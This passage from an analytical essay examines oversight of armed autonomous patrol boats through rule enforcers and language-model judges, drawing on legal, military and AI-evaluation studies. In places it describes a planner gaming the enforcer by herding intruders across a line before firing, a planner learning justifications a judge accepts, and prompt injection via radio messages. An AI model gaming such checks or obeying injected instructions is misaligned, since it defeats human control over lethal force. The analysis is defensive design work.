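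Rule 10 supplies a default for an unknown fact, as a good draft should. Besides the ten rules of engagement, the set has ten rules on workflow and ten on equipment. Every rule has a priority level, but rules that conflict can have the same level. For example, one workflow rule calls for a drone to inspect an unknown vehicle before ground vehicles move, and another requires at least one machine at every gate. Both have "High" priority. If the only available drone is also the only machine at a gate, the system cannot obey both rules, and the priority levels don't determine which one it should follow.

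In Solanki and colleagues' system, a language model plans the response to each command. A search program picks the three rules, out of thirty, whose wording most resembles the command and adds them to the model's instructions. A relevant rule that shares few words with the command may therefore never reach the planner. The same language model, given different instructions, then checks the plan against the rules, so it may well overlook the same problems it overlooked when planning.

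The test used a simulation, four small open models and ten commands. The judging model passed all ten missions planned by Gemma-2B, the smallest model, and eight of LLaMA-3.1-8B's. LLaMA passed seven under a stricter score, which required every action to occur exactly as specified and every rule to hold. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst overall, and the judging model passed none of its missions in the category that tested whether it obeyed the rules. With ten commands per model, a single mission changes a score by ten percentage points, so the ranking means little.

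The ninth command was to send everything to the east gate immediately, which would break the rule about keeping a machine at every gate. Some models sent several machines there and left other gates uncovered. This counted as a failure under the strict score, but Solanki and colleagues note that the judging model could still accept it if overall monitoring continued. A program can check this rule by counting the machines at each gate, so there was no reason to have a model judge it. Designers should give a model only the parts of a rule set that need judgment.

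Speed also matters. On a desktop processor, Gemma took an average of 4.17 seconds from command to completed mission, and Qwen took 6.79. In 4.17 seconds, two boats approaching each other at thirty knots each would close about 130 metres.

### Enforcing a rule while the system runs

Once a rule contains only checkable facts, a separate program can enforce it much faster. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built such a program for what they call social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. In their test scenario, a humanoid robot helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre. The setting is very different from a naval patrol, but the robot also has to obey rules with exceptions while something other than the enforcement program decides its next move.

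Each of the robot's nine main rules and sub-rules has the form *if* a condition holds, *then* do something, *unless* another condition holds, in which case do something else. A rule can also apply only within a certain scope, such as mealtimes. The researchers translate the rules into a formal specification, a mathematical description that a computer can run and that leaves no room for interpretation. Software can then check for contradictions before anyone switches the robot on, such as two rules that would make it open and close the same door at once.

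While the robot operates, one component turns sensor readings into conditions. For example, a temperature of 26 degrees or more becomes "the room is too warm". The enforcer feeds these conditions into the formal specification, which returns any action the robot must take, and a third component converts that action into tasks that override the robot's existing plan. The method is attractive for weapons because the enforcer does not depend on how the robot made its plan, so the planner can be a trained model that nobody fully understands.

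The robot may enter a bad state briefly, provided the enforcer can bring it back, but no one can recall a fired shell. The one change needed on a boat is therefore to put the enforcer between the planner and the gun, so that the gun cannot fire until the enforcer releases it.

De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions, and the enforcer chose the expected action in every one. It added a delay of 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, during which the two boats would close two or three metres. The enforcer's own processing took 43.6 milliseconds of the average delay, including less than two to evaluate the rules. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but rule sets with about 300 clauses still took less than 300 milliseconds, and a navy's escalation limit should need far fewer clauses.

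The test program supplied the conditions directly, so the 750 correct answers do not show whether the robot could tell that a patient was tired or a room too warm. A patrol boat would have most of its difficulty recognizing the conditions in its own rules. The expected answers also came from the rules themselves, so a perfect score shows that the enforcer follows the rules, not that the rules are right. Four academic experts reviewed the rules separately and suggested changes, which the researchers largely adopted.

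One of the exercise rules shows how a flaw can go undetected in such a test. When a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are exceptions if the patient did too few repetitions, if the robot has already encouraged the patient, and if the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse. In the formal version, each exception applies only if all the earlier ones do too. A patient who finishes all the repetitions and then feels ill therefore gets the next exercise, and this would count as correct in the test. The researchers chose this order so that the robot would not mistake low motivation for injury, and they leave severe problems to the robot's other software.

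The navy could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose its drafter had written "if the shot would land north of the line, hold fire" and added unknown position as an exception underneath. A boat that did not know its position could not establish that the shot would land north of the line, so neither the rule nor its exception would apply, and the boat could fire. The longer draft therefore puts unknown position in its opening condition.

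### The Patriot and the Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the operators fired in self-defence.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, the computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

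One of the criteria was a missing reply. Friendly aircraft carry a device called IFF, for "identification friend or foe", which answers coded radio signals automatically. The Tornado did not answer, and the computer counted this as evidence that it was hostile, although a missing reply left its identity unknown. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Procedures existed for aircraft with a broken IFF, but the crew could not follow them without knowing that theirs was broken.

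The operators obeyed their rules of engagement. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system rather than to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A drafter could require a classification to hold for, say, twenty seconds before it permits a shot, though the delay could be fatal against a real missile.

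The board listed broad criteria as only one of eight contributory factors, and a working IFF would have prevented the engagement even with those criteria. Still, the case shows that the effect of a broad trigger depends on what it triggers. If the navy defines "north of the line" too broadly, its boats hold fire too often and an officer has more proposals to read, whereas if it defines "incoming missile" too broadly, the boats can shoot down friendly aircraft. Drafters should therefore write bans broadly and permissions narrowly, and check each exception to a ban as carefully as any other permission.

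### Gotovina and the 200-metre test

In August 1995 the Croatian army shelled Knin and three other towns during Operation Storm, its campaign to retake the Krajina region from Serb forces. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried Ante Gotovina, the general who commanded the southern part of the operation. The trial judges had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets or at the towns themselves. Under the rule they adopted, a shell that landed within 200 metres of a legitimate target counted as aimed at that target, and any shell that landed farther away counted as evidence of an unlawful attack. In 2011 they convicted Gotovina, partly on this basis, and sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

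Few shells landed beyond the test's 200-metre limit. Gotovina's lawyers, in the *Appellant's Brief of Ante Gotovina* (2011), put the total at about 1,205 shells and the share beyond the limit at 5.5 per cent. Townley gives 4.5 per cent, and *Significant Problems with the Gotovina Expert Report (Updated)* (2012), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, gives just under 5 per cent.

No share could be exact, because the evidence of where the shells landed was poor. SENSE Centar, an archive of reporting on the tribunal, records that the judges counted 900 shells fired on Knin over two days but could not establish where many of them had landed. According to the defence, the evidence for 40 of the roughly 50 shells that the judges placed beyond the limit in Knin came from one witness, who had counted explosions while travelling through the town in an armoured vehicle.

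The 200-metre figure had no clear source either. A Dutch artillery expert had testified about guns firing from 14.5 kilometres. He estimated errors of up to 55 metres from internal causes, plus 18 to 60 metres for each external factor, such as wind, and said that errors grow with distance. The Croatian artillery chief put the range error at 70 to 75 metres at a distance of 26 kilometres. A former UN officer considered a first shot acceptable if it landed within 400 metres. The guns firing on Knin stood 25 to 27 kilometres away, and the army also used rocket launchers, which were less accurate. Yet the judges applied the 200-metre figure to every weapon in all four towns.

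According to ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary for Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012), the appeal judges held unanimously that the trial judges had been wrong to adopt a 200-metre margin with no link to the evidence. A majority, with two judges dissenting, held that without this margin the remaining evidence could not prove that the shelling was unlawful, and reversed all of Gotovina's convictions. The defence had argued that only 13 impacts would fall outside a 400-metre limit, and the prosecution did not rebut this. The prosecution did point to shells that had landed 700 to 800 metres from any identified target. The majority replied that gunners might have been aiming at moving targets in Knin, such as military trucks, so even distant impacts left room for doubt.

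Some critics objected to any limit of this kind. SENSE Centar reported that twelve military experts told the appeal judges that military practice had never established a 200-metre limit. But Townley notes that some participants in discussions of the Red Cross's 1956 draft rules had already suggested a 300-metre limit on destruction around a target. States later adopted the standard of proportionality instead.

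Townley also explains that such tests remain attractive because outsiders who judge an attack rarely see the attacker's targeting data, so they judge by its effects. The trial judges could count craters but not see where the gunners had aimed. If the boats logged each aiming point, the navy's reviewers would not have to infer the aim from the splash.

The navy can also calculate its own number. In the longer draft, a boat must hold fire if a shot "could" land north of the line, so the navy needs to define "could" with a margin. Suppose, for illustration, that the error in the boat's position has a standard deviation of 30 metres and the scatter of its shells has a standard deviation of 40 metres. If the two errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres. With a margin of three times that, the boat needs an order for any shot aimed less than 150 metres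 south of the line. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one in 740 shots aimed at the edge of the margin would land north of the line.

If jamming raised the typical position error to 120 metres, the combined error would be about 126 metres, and roughly 12 per cent of those shots would cross. A reviewer can check every step of this calculation and change the margin when the weapon changes, which nobody could do with the tribunal's 200 metres.

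### Counting the line rule's errors

Even with perfect navigation and accurate guns, the line rule makes mistakes. Of the patrol's 1,000 proposals a year, suppose that the simple version, with no margin, gives these results (all figures are illustrative):

| | Escalatory | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 70 | 100 | 170 |
| Allowed | 30 | 800 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

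The rule misses 30 of the 100 escalatory shots, or about one every twelve days. It also blocks 100 of the 900 harmless ones, or 11 per cent. An officer would receive 170 proposals a year, roughly one every two days, most of them harmless.

All 130 errors come from the choice of trigger fact, so better sensors would not remove any of them. The 30 missed escalations are shots at targets like the coastguard cutter on the near side of the line, and the 100 false blocks are shots at targets like the mine on the far side. A second trigger fact, such as the target's length, could catch some of the missed escalations, but it would also block harmless shots at large empty barges.

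The counts also depend on how the rule treats unknown facts. Suppose the boats have no reliable position for 10 per cent of proposals, spread evenly over all four groups. If "unknown" means hold fire, the boats also hold back 83 of the 830 shots the rule would have allowed. Missed escalations fall from 30 to 27, and false blocks rise from 100 to 180. If "unknown" means the boats may fire, they take 17 of the 170 shots the rule would have blocked. Missed escalations then rise from 30 to 37, and false blocks fall from 100 to 90.

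So the cautious default prevents ten missed escalations a year and adds 90 false blocks, which gives officers 100 more proposals to decide. Using the earlier cost comparison's values of 1,000 units for a missed escalation and 10 for an officer's decision, the default adds 1,000 units in decisions and avoids 10,000 in missed escalations. The comparison leaves out what happens to the boats while they wait for an answer, which could matter a great deal if an opponent is jamming them in order to attack.

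### Staying just inside the line

The count of 30 depends on next year's encounters resembling this year's, which they probably won't once an opponent knows the rule. An opponent who wants to harass the patrol can keep its vessels just north of the line, where the boats may not fire without an order. An opponent who wants an incident to complain about can send a crewed vessel just south of the line, where the boats may fire without one. Either way, the opponent chooses the cases that the rule handles worst, so the error rate rises even though the boats apply the rule as before.

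The boat's own planner can cause the same problem without any hostile intent. Suppose its training rewards it for stopping intruders, and the enforcer blocks its shots to the north. The planner may find that it earns more reward by blocking an intruder's way home until the intruder turns south, and then firing. The enforcer would allow each shot because it complies with the rule, but together the shots could start the fight that the rule was meant to prevent. A more capable planner would probably find more plans like this, since it searches more widely for ones the enforcer will accept.

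Drafters can respond in several ways, each with drawbacks. The simplest is to set the trigger well short of where real harm begins, so that an opponent or a planner working at the edge still does little damage, but this adds false blocks. The navy can also keep the exact trigger secret or change it at random. But a secret limit cannot reassure the other side, and patient probing may reveal it anyway. If the navy varies the number, the boats must log which value applied to each shot, or reviewers cannot check any of the shots.

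A rule can also cover a series of actions. The navy might require an order for every shot in a sector once the boats have fired there three times in a day. A program can keep that count, and the rule would catch some of the gradual escalation that checks on single shots miss. Rules about manoeuvre are harder to write. A ban on driving other vessels across the line would address the planner's trick, but a boat that blocks an intruder's way home may look much like one that is keeping station. The drafter would need further trigger facts, such as how close the boat came and how often it changed course to stay in the way.

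The records can show where the rule next needs amending. If shots cluster in the last hundred metres before the trigger and are rare just past it, something is probably steering towards that edge, and the rule's expiry date gives the navy a set time to deal with it. But each amendment makes the rule longer and creates new edges. Sooner or later a drafter will want to add "or any other action with the same effect", but a program cannot check that phrase because deciding what has the same effect takes judgment.

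## Letting a trained model apply a standard

A trained model can at least attempt judgments that an ordinary program cannot make, such as whether a shot amounts to a serious escalation. How good it has to be depends partly on how well people do the same job. Navies have long expected officers to apply similar standards within minutes, and one of the worst results is well documented.

### Hostile intent aboard the Vincennes

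American rules of engagement let a commander fire in self-defence against a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force. An officer can usually see a hostile act but must infer hostile intent from how a ship or aircraft behaves. The threatened force does not have to be immediate to count as "imminent".

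On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas and approached. American ships in the Gulf could already fire when they perceived that Iranian forces had hostile intent towards them. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) recounts that President Reagan had recently also let them engage Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant ships. The crew of the *Vincennes* mistook the aircraft for an F-14 fighter, and Captain Will Rogers had it shot down. It was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people aboard died.

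Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the Secretary of Defense approved its report that August, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the report's findings with the first public account by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, at more than 500 miles per hour, outside the normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing at 10,000 feet, at 400 to 475 miles per hour, inside the corridor. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the data tapes show the aircraft sending a single identification code throughout, while people in the ship's operations room reported a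 different code, associated with Iranian F-14s.

The Pentagon nevertheless concluded that Rogers had met the standard. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the captain "acted reasonably" given the operating environment, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported. The inquiry gave great weight to the aircraft's failure to answer 12 broadcast warnings. It also faulted an officer for passing information to the captain without properly verifying it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

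Rogers applied the standard to a false description of the aircraft. A model judge given the same reports of a fighter that would not answer would probably have found hostile intent too. A model working from the ship's own tapes would have had data showing that the aircraft was climbing. Connecting a judge directly to the sensors therefore has a real advantage, though the Patriot computer in Kuwait also worked from sensor data and still classified a Tornado as a missile.

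Crowe told reporters that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight. Doubt therefore counted in favour of firing, whereas under an escalation limit it should normally count against firing. If a trained model makes this judgment, the navy has to set the burden of proof as a number.

### From words to a block

Suppose a boat proposes to fire on a vessel 600 metres away. If a language model judges the proposal, its instructions need to state the standard in words, for instance *Would a reasonable commander regard this shot as a serious escalation?* The navy could instead train a smaller model on past cases that officers have judged. That model would learn the standard from those examples, so the wording would hardly matter.

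Other software then assembles a description of the situation: the vessel's track, what the cameras have recognised, the weapon, the last hour's events and the orders in force. The judge cannot weigh anything the description leaves out. If the description doesn't mention that the two governments are holding talks that week, the judge will assess the shot as though they were not.

The model uses the description to produce a verdict, a score or a set of reasons. Reasons are useful to reviewers if they are the ones that actually led to the model's output, but the decision to fire has to be a yes or a no. When the model gives a score, ordinary code blocks the shot if the score is at or above a cut-off.

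The losses from the two errors determine the best cut-off. Let *s* be the probability that the officers' panel would call the shot escalatory. With the earlier illustrative figures, letting the boat fire has an expected loss of 1,000*s*, and blocking the shot has a loss of 10 because an officer must then decide. Blocking has the lower expected loss whenever *s* is above 0.01, so the boat should hold fire if the chance of serious escalation exceeds 1 per cent.

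If a cut-off that low seems absurd, the assigned losses probably leave something out. Suppose that delaying a harmless shot adds a loss of 100, because the mine drifts away or the attacker gets closer. The loss from blocking is then 10 + 100(1 − *s*), and the two options are equal at *s* = 0.1. This one assumption about delay raises the cut-off tenfold, so whoever sets it needs to know what the boats are protecting.

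This calculation works only if the score can be read as a probability. Of every 100 proposed shots that the model scores at 0.3, the panel should call about 30 escalatory. A model can rank shots well and still fail this test, for example by giving 0.9 to shots that the panel calls escalatory only half the time. The navy can correct such a model by comparing its scores with the panel's verdicts, provided the panel has judged enough cases like the ones the boats will meet.

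### What a perfect score can hide

The most striking evidence for model judges comes from *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which tested the language model GPT-5 on an invented case that the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 American federal judges. A passenger is severely injured in a friend's car, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska does not, so the judge must decide which state's law applies.

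Some judges had to use Wyoming's rule, which selects the state where the accident happened. Others had to use South Dakota's standard, which selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Under the standard, the experimenters counted the state where both people lived as the correct answer. They also varied where the accident happened and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic, which made eight versions. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times.

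The model gave the expected answer in all 200 decisions, under both the rule and the standard, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy made no significant difference to the model's decisions or the judges'. The judges seemed to dislike the cap, which they applied in 31 per cent of their decisions when the expected figure was 46 per cent. The shortfall was 17 percentage points under the standard and 8 under the rule, which suggests that some judges used the looser wording to reach a result they thought fair.

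But Posner and Saran are not sure that the standard had only one right answer. It requires courts to consider several connections, including where the injury occurred, and the legal materials in the case file allow courts to depart from the law of the shared home state. A judge who weighed the connections and chose the law of the accident state may have been using the discretion that a standard gives. If so, GPT-5 got its perfect score by treating the standard as a rule: always apply the law of the shared home state.

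Another model in the study, GPT-4.1, followed South Dakota's standard in 100 per cent of its decisions and Wyoming's rule in none. Because the accident never happened in the shared home state, it must have chosen the home state every time, whichever law it was supposed to apply. Anyone who had tested it only on the standard would have thought it applied the standard perfectly. A navy could make the same mistake if every escalatory case in its test involved a large vessel and every harmless one a small object. A model that had learned only to block shots at large targets would pass that test but still let a boat fire on a dinghy full of sailors.

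Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer 92 per cent of the time, Llama 4 Maverick 75 per cent and Llama 4 Scout 50 per cent. The general claim that language models can apply a standard is therefore not enough to justify buying a particular one.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026), an earlier experiment by the same pair, used an appeal from another case at the tribunal that tried Gotovina. The 31 federal judges who had decided the appeal tended to favour a sympathetic defendant and to discount precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, much as law students had. Prompts telling it to decide more like an experienced judge did not change this. On an autonomous boat, a model that ignores irrelevant provocation would be useful. But experienced officers sometimes depart from the obvious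 reading of an order because they can foresee its consequences, and a model trained on official texts may not learn when to do so.

### Reasonable to whom?

Another way to test a model judge is to compare its answers with people's, without assuming that any answer is correct. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions to 26 models and 500 people, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and how many minutes a traffic stop should take. About half the people gave a reasonable amount and the rest gave an ideal one. Each model gave a reasonable amount 20 times for every question, as a number without any reasoning.

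The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones, but on 20 of the 25 questions the spread differed significantly, usually because the models' answers clustered much more tightly. People disagreed about the landlord's notice, as one would expect with a standard, but most models answered 24 hours, as if a rule had settled the matter. That answer may have come from an actual rule, since some American states set 24 hours by statute.

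Where the models' answers differed from people's, they often favoured the government. The median person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. For a defendant's wait before a criminal trial, people's answer was 6 weeks and the models' was 12. The models' answers also most resembled those of older, white, male and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues treat these results as suggestive. If the same tendency extended to the use of force, a model judge might allow its own navy to do more than the public would accept.

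For the patrol, the model should be compared with the officers' panel, whose members also differ from the general public. The clustering matters whichever group is used for comparison. If ten officers split six to four on a shot, the navy can see that the case is close and deserves a human decision. It can't see this from a model that gives the same answer twenty times out of twenty.

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published studies of lay judgment with models in place of people, in nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models reproduced some patterns that legal textbooks would not predict. For example, when judging whether someone was careless, both ordinary people and the models gave more weight to whether the behaviour was normal than to its costs and benefits. But Arbel also found another kind of mismatch. The models were better at identifying which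 facts matter than at judging how much each one matters, and they exaggerated some effects and understated others.

With a cut-off, the outcome depends on how much each fact changes the score. A model may correctly raise its score because a vessel has a crew but raise it too little, leaving a shot at a coastguard cutter just below the cut-off.

None of these experiments tested escalation. They covered subjects such as landlords and car accidents, on which people have written a great deal for models to learn from. Few people have written about armed uncrewed boats meeting a hostile navy, and much of what navies know about such encounters is secret. Success on the legal questions makes success at sea more plausible, but it doesn't provide a figure that a navy could use in its calculations.

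### Who gets to address the judge

A good advocate can win a weak case in court. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens with model judges. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, so that either outcome was defensible. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Suttle and Lillis then presented pairs of opposing arguments to 20 model judges, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings.

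The software assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should win about half the time if the quality of advocacy doesn't affect the judge. If two advocates win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* contests, Suttle and Lillis define the judge's persuadability as |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / (2*n*). This is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, persuadability ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, depending on the judge. The stronger advocate therefore won between 63 per cent and just over 90 per cent of the time, although it argued the better and worse sides equally often.

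The stronger advocate won 66 to 79 per cent of these contests when the large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were the judges, and 83 to 91 per cent when DeepSeek's models were. The difference matters to a navy because a boat that may lose radio contact needs a judge it can run on board, and DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can run them on their own hardware. A low figure can mean that a judge is hard to persuade, but it can also mean that the judge cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one and prefers whichever comes first. Follow-up tests suggested that this second explanation was true of some of the models.

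The patrol boat's planner would act as an advocate if it wrote a justification for each shot it proposed, and it might learn in training which justifications the judge accepts. The safest design gives the judge a description that separate software builds from sensor data, and none of the planner's text. A designer could add another model to argue against every shot, but the judge's decision would then depend partly on which model argued more persuasively.

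The opponent also supplies part of the description. Ships broadcast their identity and course by radio, and either can be false. A crew can make a vessel look empty by staying below deck, which might lead the boat to cause the incident the opponent wants. If the judge is a language model and the description includes transcribed radio messages, a message could contain an instruction meant for the model, perhaps with a claim that a commander has already approved the shot. Designers can keep free text out of the description or mark it as untrusted, but the description must still include information about the other vessel, and the opponent controls how that vessel looks.

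With the line rule, an opponent needs only a chart to find the limit. The limit a trained model applies is harder to find, which is an advantage at first. But an opponent who obtains the model, or a similar one, can try thousands of approaches in simulation and use only the successful ones at sea.

### The same question in different words

A language model's verdict can depend on how a standard is phrased, whereas a rule with checkable facts gives the same result under any phrasing as long as the code stays the same. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this effect of phrasing for 25 model judges on 880 items. The judges had to decide whether statements were true, how coherent summaries were, which of two passages was more relevant and which of two responses was better. Each item came with two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and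 "Is the following statement accurate?"

Models can also contradict themselves when the wording stays the same, so each judge saw every item four times, twice with each instruction. The researchers subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on identical wording from its agreement across wordings. In a hypothetical case, if a judge repeated its verdict on 97 per cent of items when nothing changed and on 90 per cent when the wording did, rewording would lower its agreement by 7 percentage points. Over the patrol's 1,000 proposals, a drop that size would mean that replacing one harmless-looking phrase changed about 70 more verdicts a year than chance variation alone.

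Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop exceeded the researchers' threshold for a practically meaningful effect. The largest drop, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated summaries from one to five. Among models from the same family, size did not predict stability. The measure does not assess accuracy, because a judge that gets every item wrong still receives a perfect score if its answers are the same under both wordings.

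This is a problem for the cut-off because it needs a score, and scores may be the least stable kind of answer to ask for. One solution is to ask a yes-or-no question in ten wordings and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. That takes ten times the computation, and the boat may have only seconds. The language model in the checkpoint system already needed several seconds for a single mission.

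*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found larger problems with older models. The study gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes and asked, in nine ways, whether the policy covered the loss. Some versions asked whether the customer was *not* covered, or offered "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Small changes like these could reverse the conclusion, and the models' judgments agreed at best moderately with those of people who considered the same disputes. The paper warns that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit this sensitivity to wording by choosing the phrasing. Newer models may be steadier. When Posner and Saran changed their instructions to GPT-5, telling it that it was in an experiment and directing it to consider sympathy, it still gave the expected answer every time.

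A navy can run a simple check on the judge by also asking the question in reverse. If the judge answers yes both to "Is this shot a serious escalation?" and to "Is this shot free of any serious escalation?", at least one answer is wrong. The boat should then treat the verdict as unknown and hold fire, as it would under the rule if it could not determine its position. The navy should also treat the instructions as part of the weapon's software and repeat the tests after any change in wording.

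### Rewriting the standard until readers agree

Some of the inconsistency comes from the standard itself. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, asked five models whether chatbot conversations complied with 56 principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For the principle that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in over 85 per cent of them.

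He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. In one, they told all five models to follow the same convention for interpreting a principle, as courts do with statutes. For instance, the models might read it narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. This usually reduced disagreement, but the most effective convention varied by principle. A navy could similarly tell its judge to read "serious" broadly when in doubt, though this would cause more false blocks.

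The other remedy was to rewrite the text, as an agency does when it turns a vague statute into regulations. One model interpreted each principle as twelve different reasonable readers might. Another model proposed rewrites, and the software kept the one on which these simulated readers disagreed least. Disagreement was measured by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of readers who give each verdict. Entropy is 1 if the twelve readers split six to six, about 0.41 if only one dissents, and 0 if they all agree.

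For the five most disputed principles, small wording changes brought the average close to zero on 5,000 new conversations. The average for the instruction to "minimize overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.413 to 0.033 when it was reworded to prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm. The method can also change what a principle requires. A duty to "discourage and oppose" torture became a ban on promoting or condoning it, which a response can satisfy by never mentioning the subject. Most human reviewers did not think the selected rewrites substantially changed the meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between readers does not guarantee that the text still expresses what its author intended.

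The same could happen to the patrol's standard. Suppose the software replaces "a serious escalation" with "firing aimed at a person or a government vessel". Readers would agree about the drifting mine and the coastguard cutter. They would also agree that the boat may fire a warning shot ahead of a foreign destroyer, since it aims the shot at the sea, even though that might be the most dangerous shot of the year. The rewrite would remove the disagreement by making the standard under-inclusive.

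A better procedure would score each rewrite on how often readers agree with the panel's verdicts as well as with each other. The navy should reject a rewrite that leads readers to agree on the wrong answer. If no wording gets them to agree on the right one, an officer should probably decide the case.

### Counting the model judge's errors

Suppose that the model judge catches 90 per cent of the patrol's escalatory proposals and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the harmless ones. No study has measured such rates for a real system, so these figures are illustrative like the rest. In a year of 1,000 proposals, the results are:

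| | Escalatory | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Allowed | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The judge misses 10 escalatory shots and blocks 45 harmless ones, while the line rule misses 30 and blocks 100. Two-thirds of the proposals that the judge sends to officers are escalatory, compared with 41 per cent under the rule, so officers have more reason to take each one seriously.

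Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The next table adds a lower and a higher cut-off, with invented but plausible rates. It weights each missed escalation at 1,000 and each proposal that an officer must decide at 10, and leaves out the harm from delay.

| Limit | Missed escalations | False blocks | Sent to officers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line rule | 30 | 100 | 170 | 31,700 |
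| Model, high cut-off | 25 | 9 | 84 | 25,840 |
| Model, middle cut-off | 10 | 45 | 135 | 11,350 |
| Model, low cut-off | 3 | 180 | 277 | 5,770 |

At the middle cut-off, the model judge saves 20,350 units a year compared with the rule, far more than the 2,000 by which the rule was cheaper in the earlier example, where validation cost 2,450. Even after subtracting that 2,000, and with false blocks still at 45, the judge remains the better choice as long as it misses no more than 28 of the 100 escalatory shots. It can therefore beat this particular rule without being excellent, but it has to catch at least 72 per cent of those shots at sea, against an opponent, and the navy has to know that it does.

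An opponent can quickly erase this margin. If a hostile navy arranges 20 of the 100 escalatory encounters so that the judge catches only half of them, misses rise from 10 to 18. If it does this with all 100, misses rise to 50, which is worse than the rule's original 30. The rule would also miss more encounters against such an opponent, but its weak points are visible in advance, whereas a model's may be discovered only after someone has exploited them.

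A second judge reduces missed escalations only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges with the same error rates make their mistakes independently, and either can block a shot, both miss the same escalation only 1 per cent of the time. The patrol would then miss one escalatory shot a year and falsely block about 88 harmless ones. If the judges make exactly the same mistakes, the patrol still misses 10. Patel and colleagues found that answers clustered across models from six companies, so a navy that buys its judges from two suppliers should not assume that their errors are independent.

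### The comparison with officers

Supporters of model judges can fairly reply that human judgment is opaque and variable too. Nobody can inspect a captain's reasoning, and an officer may not know why a contact felt threatening. Federal judges with 50 minutes and a full case file gave the expected answer about half the time. In 1988, two American crews watching the same aircraft reached opposite conclusions. According to the Iran Chamber Society, USS *Sides* identified Flight 655 as non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired at it.

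The reply works against anyone who demands complete explanations or perfect consistency from a model judge, since no officer could provide either. It also shows that the navy should compare the model with real officers, who have seconds to decide and imperfect reports, rather than with the panel, which has unlimited time. If officers under those conditions would miss 20 of the 100 escalatory shots, a model that misses 10 is an improvement, even if no one understands how it works.

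The argument does less to show that the two kinds of variation are equally harmful. A deception that fools one captain may fail against the next, and no opponent can rehearse against a captain ten thousand times. Some human variation is also the discretion that a standard is meant to allow. The judges who avoided the damages cap may have been careless, or they may have thought it unjust to leave an injured passenger with a third of her losses. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner said that in a case close enough to go either way, a human should flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

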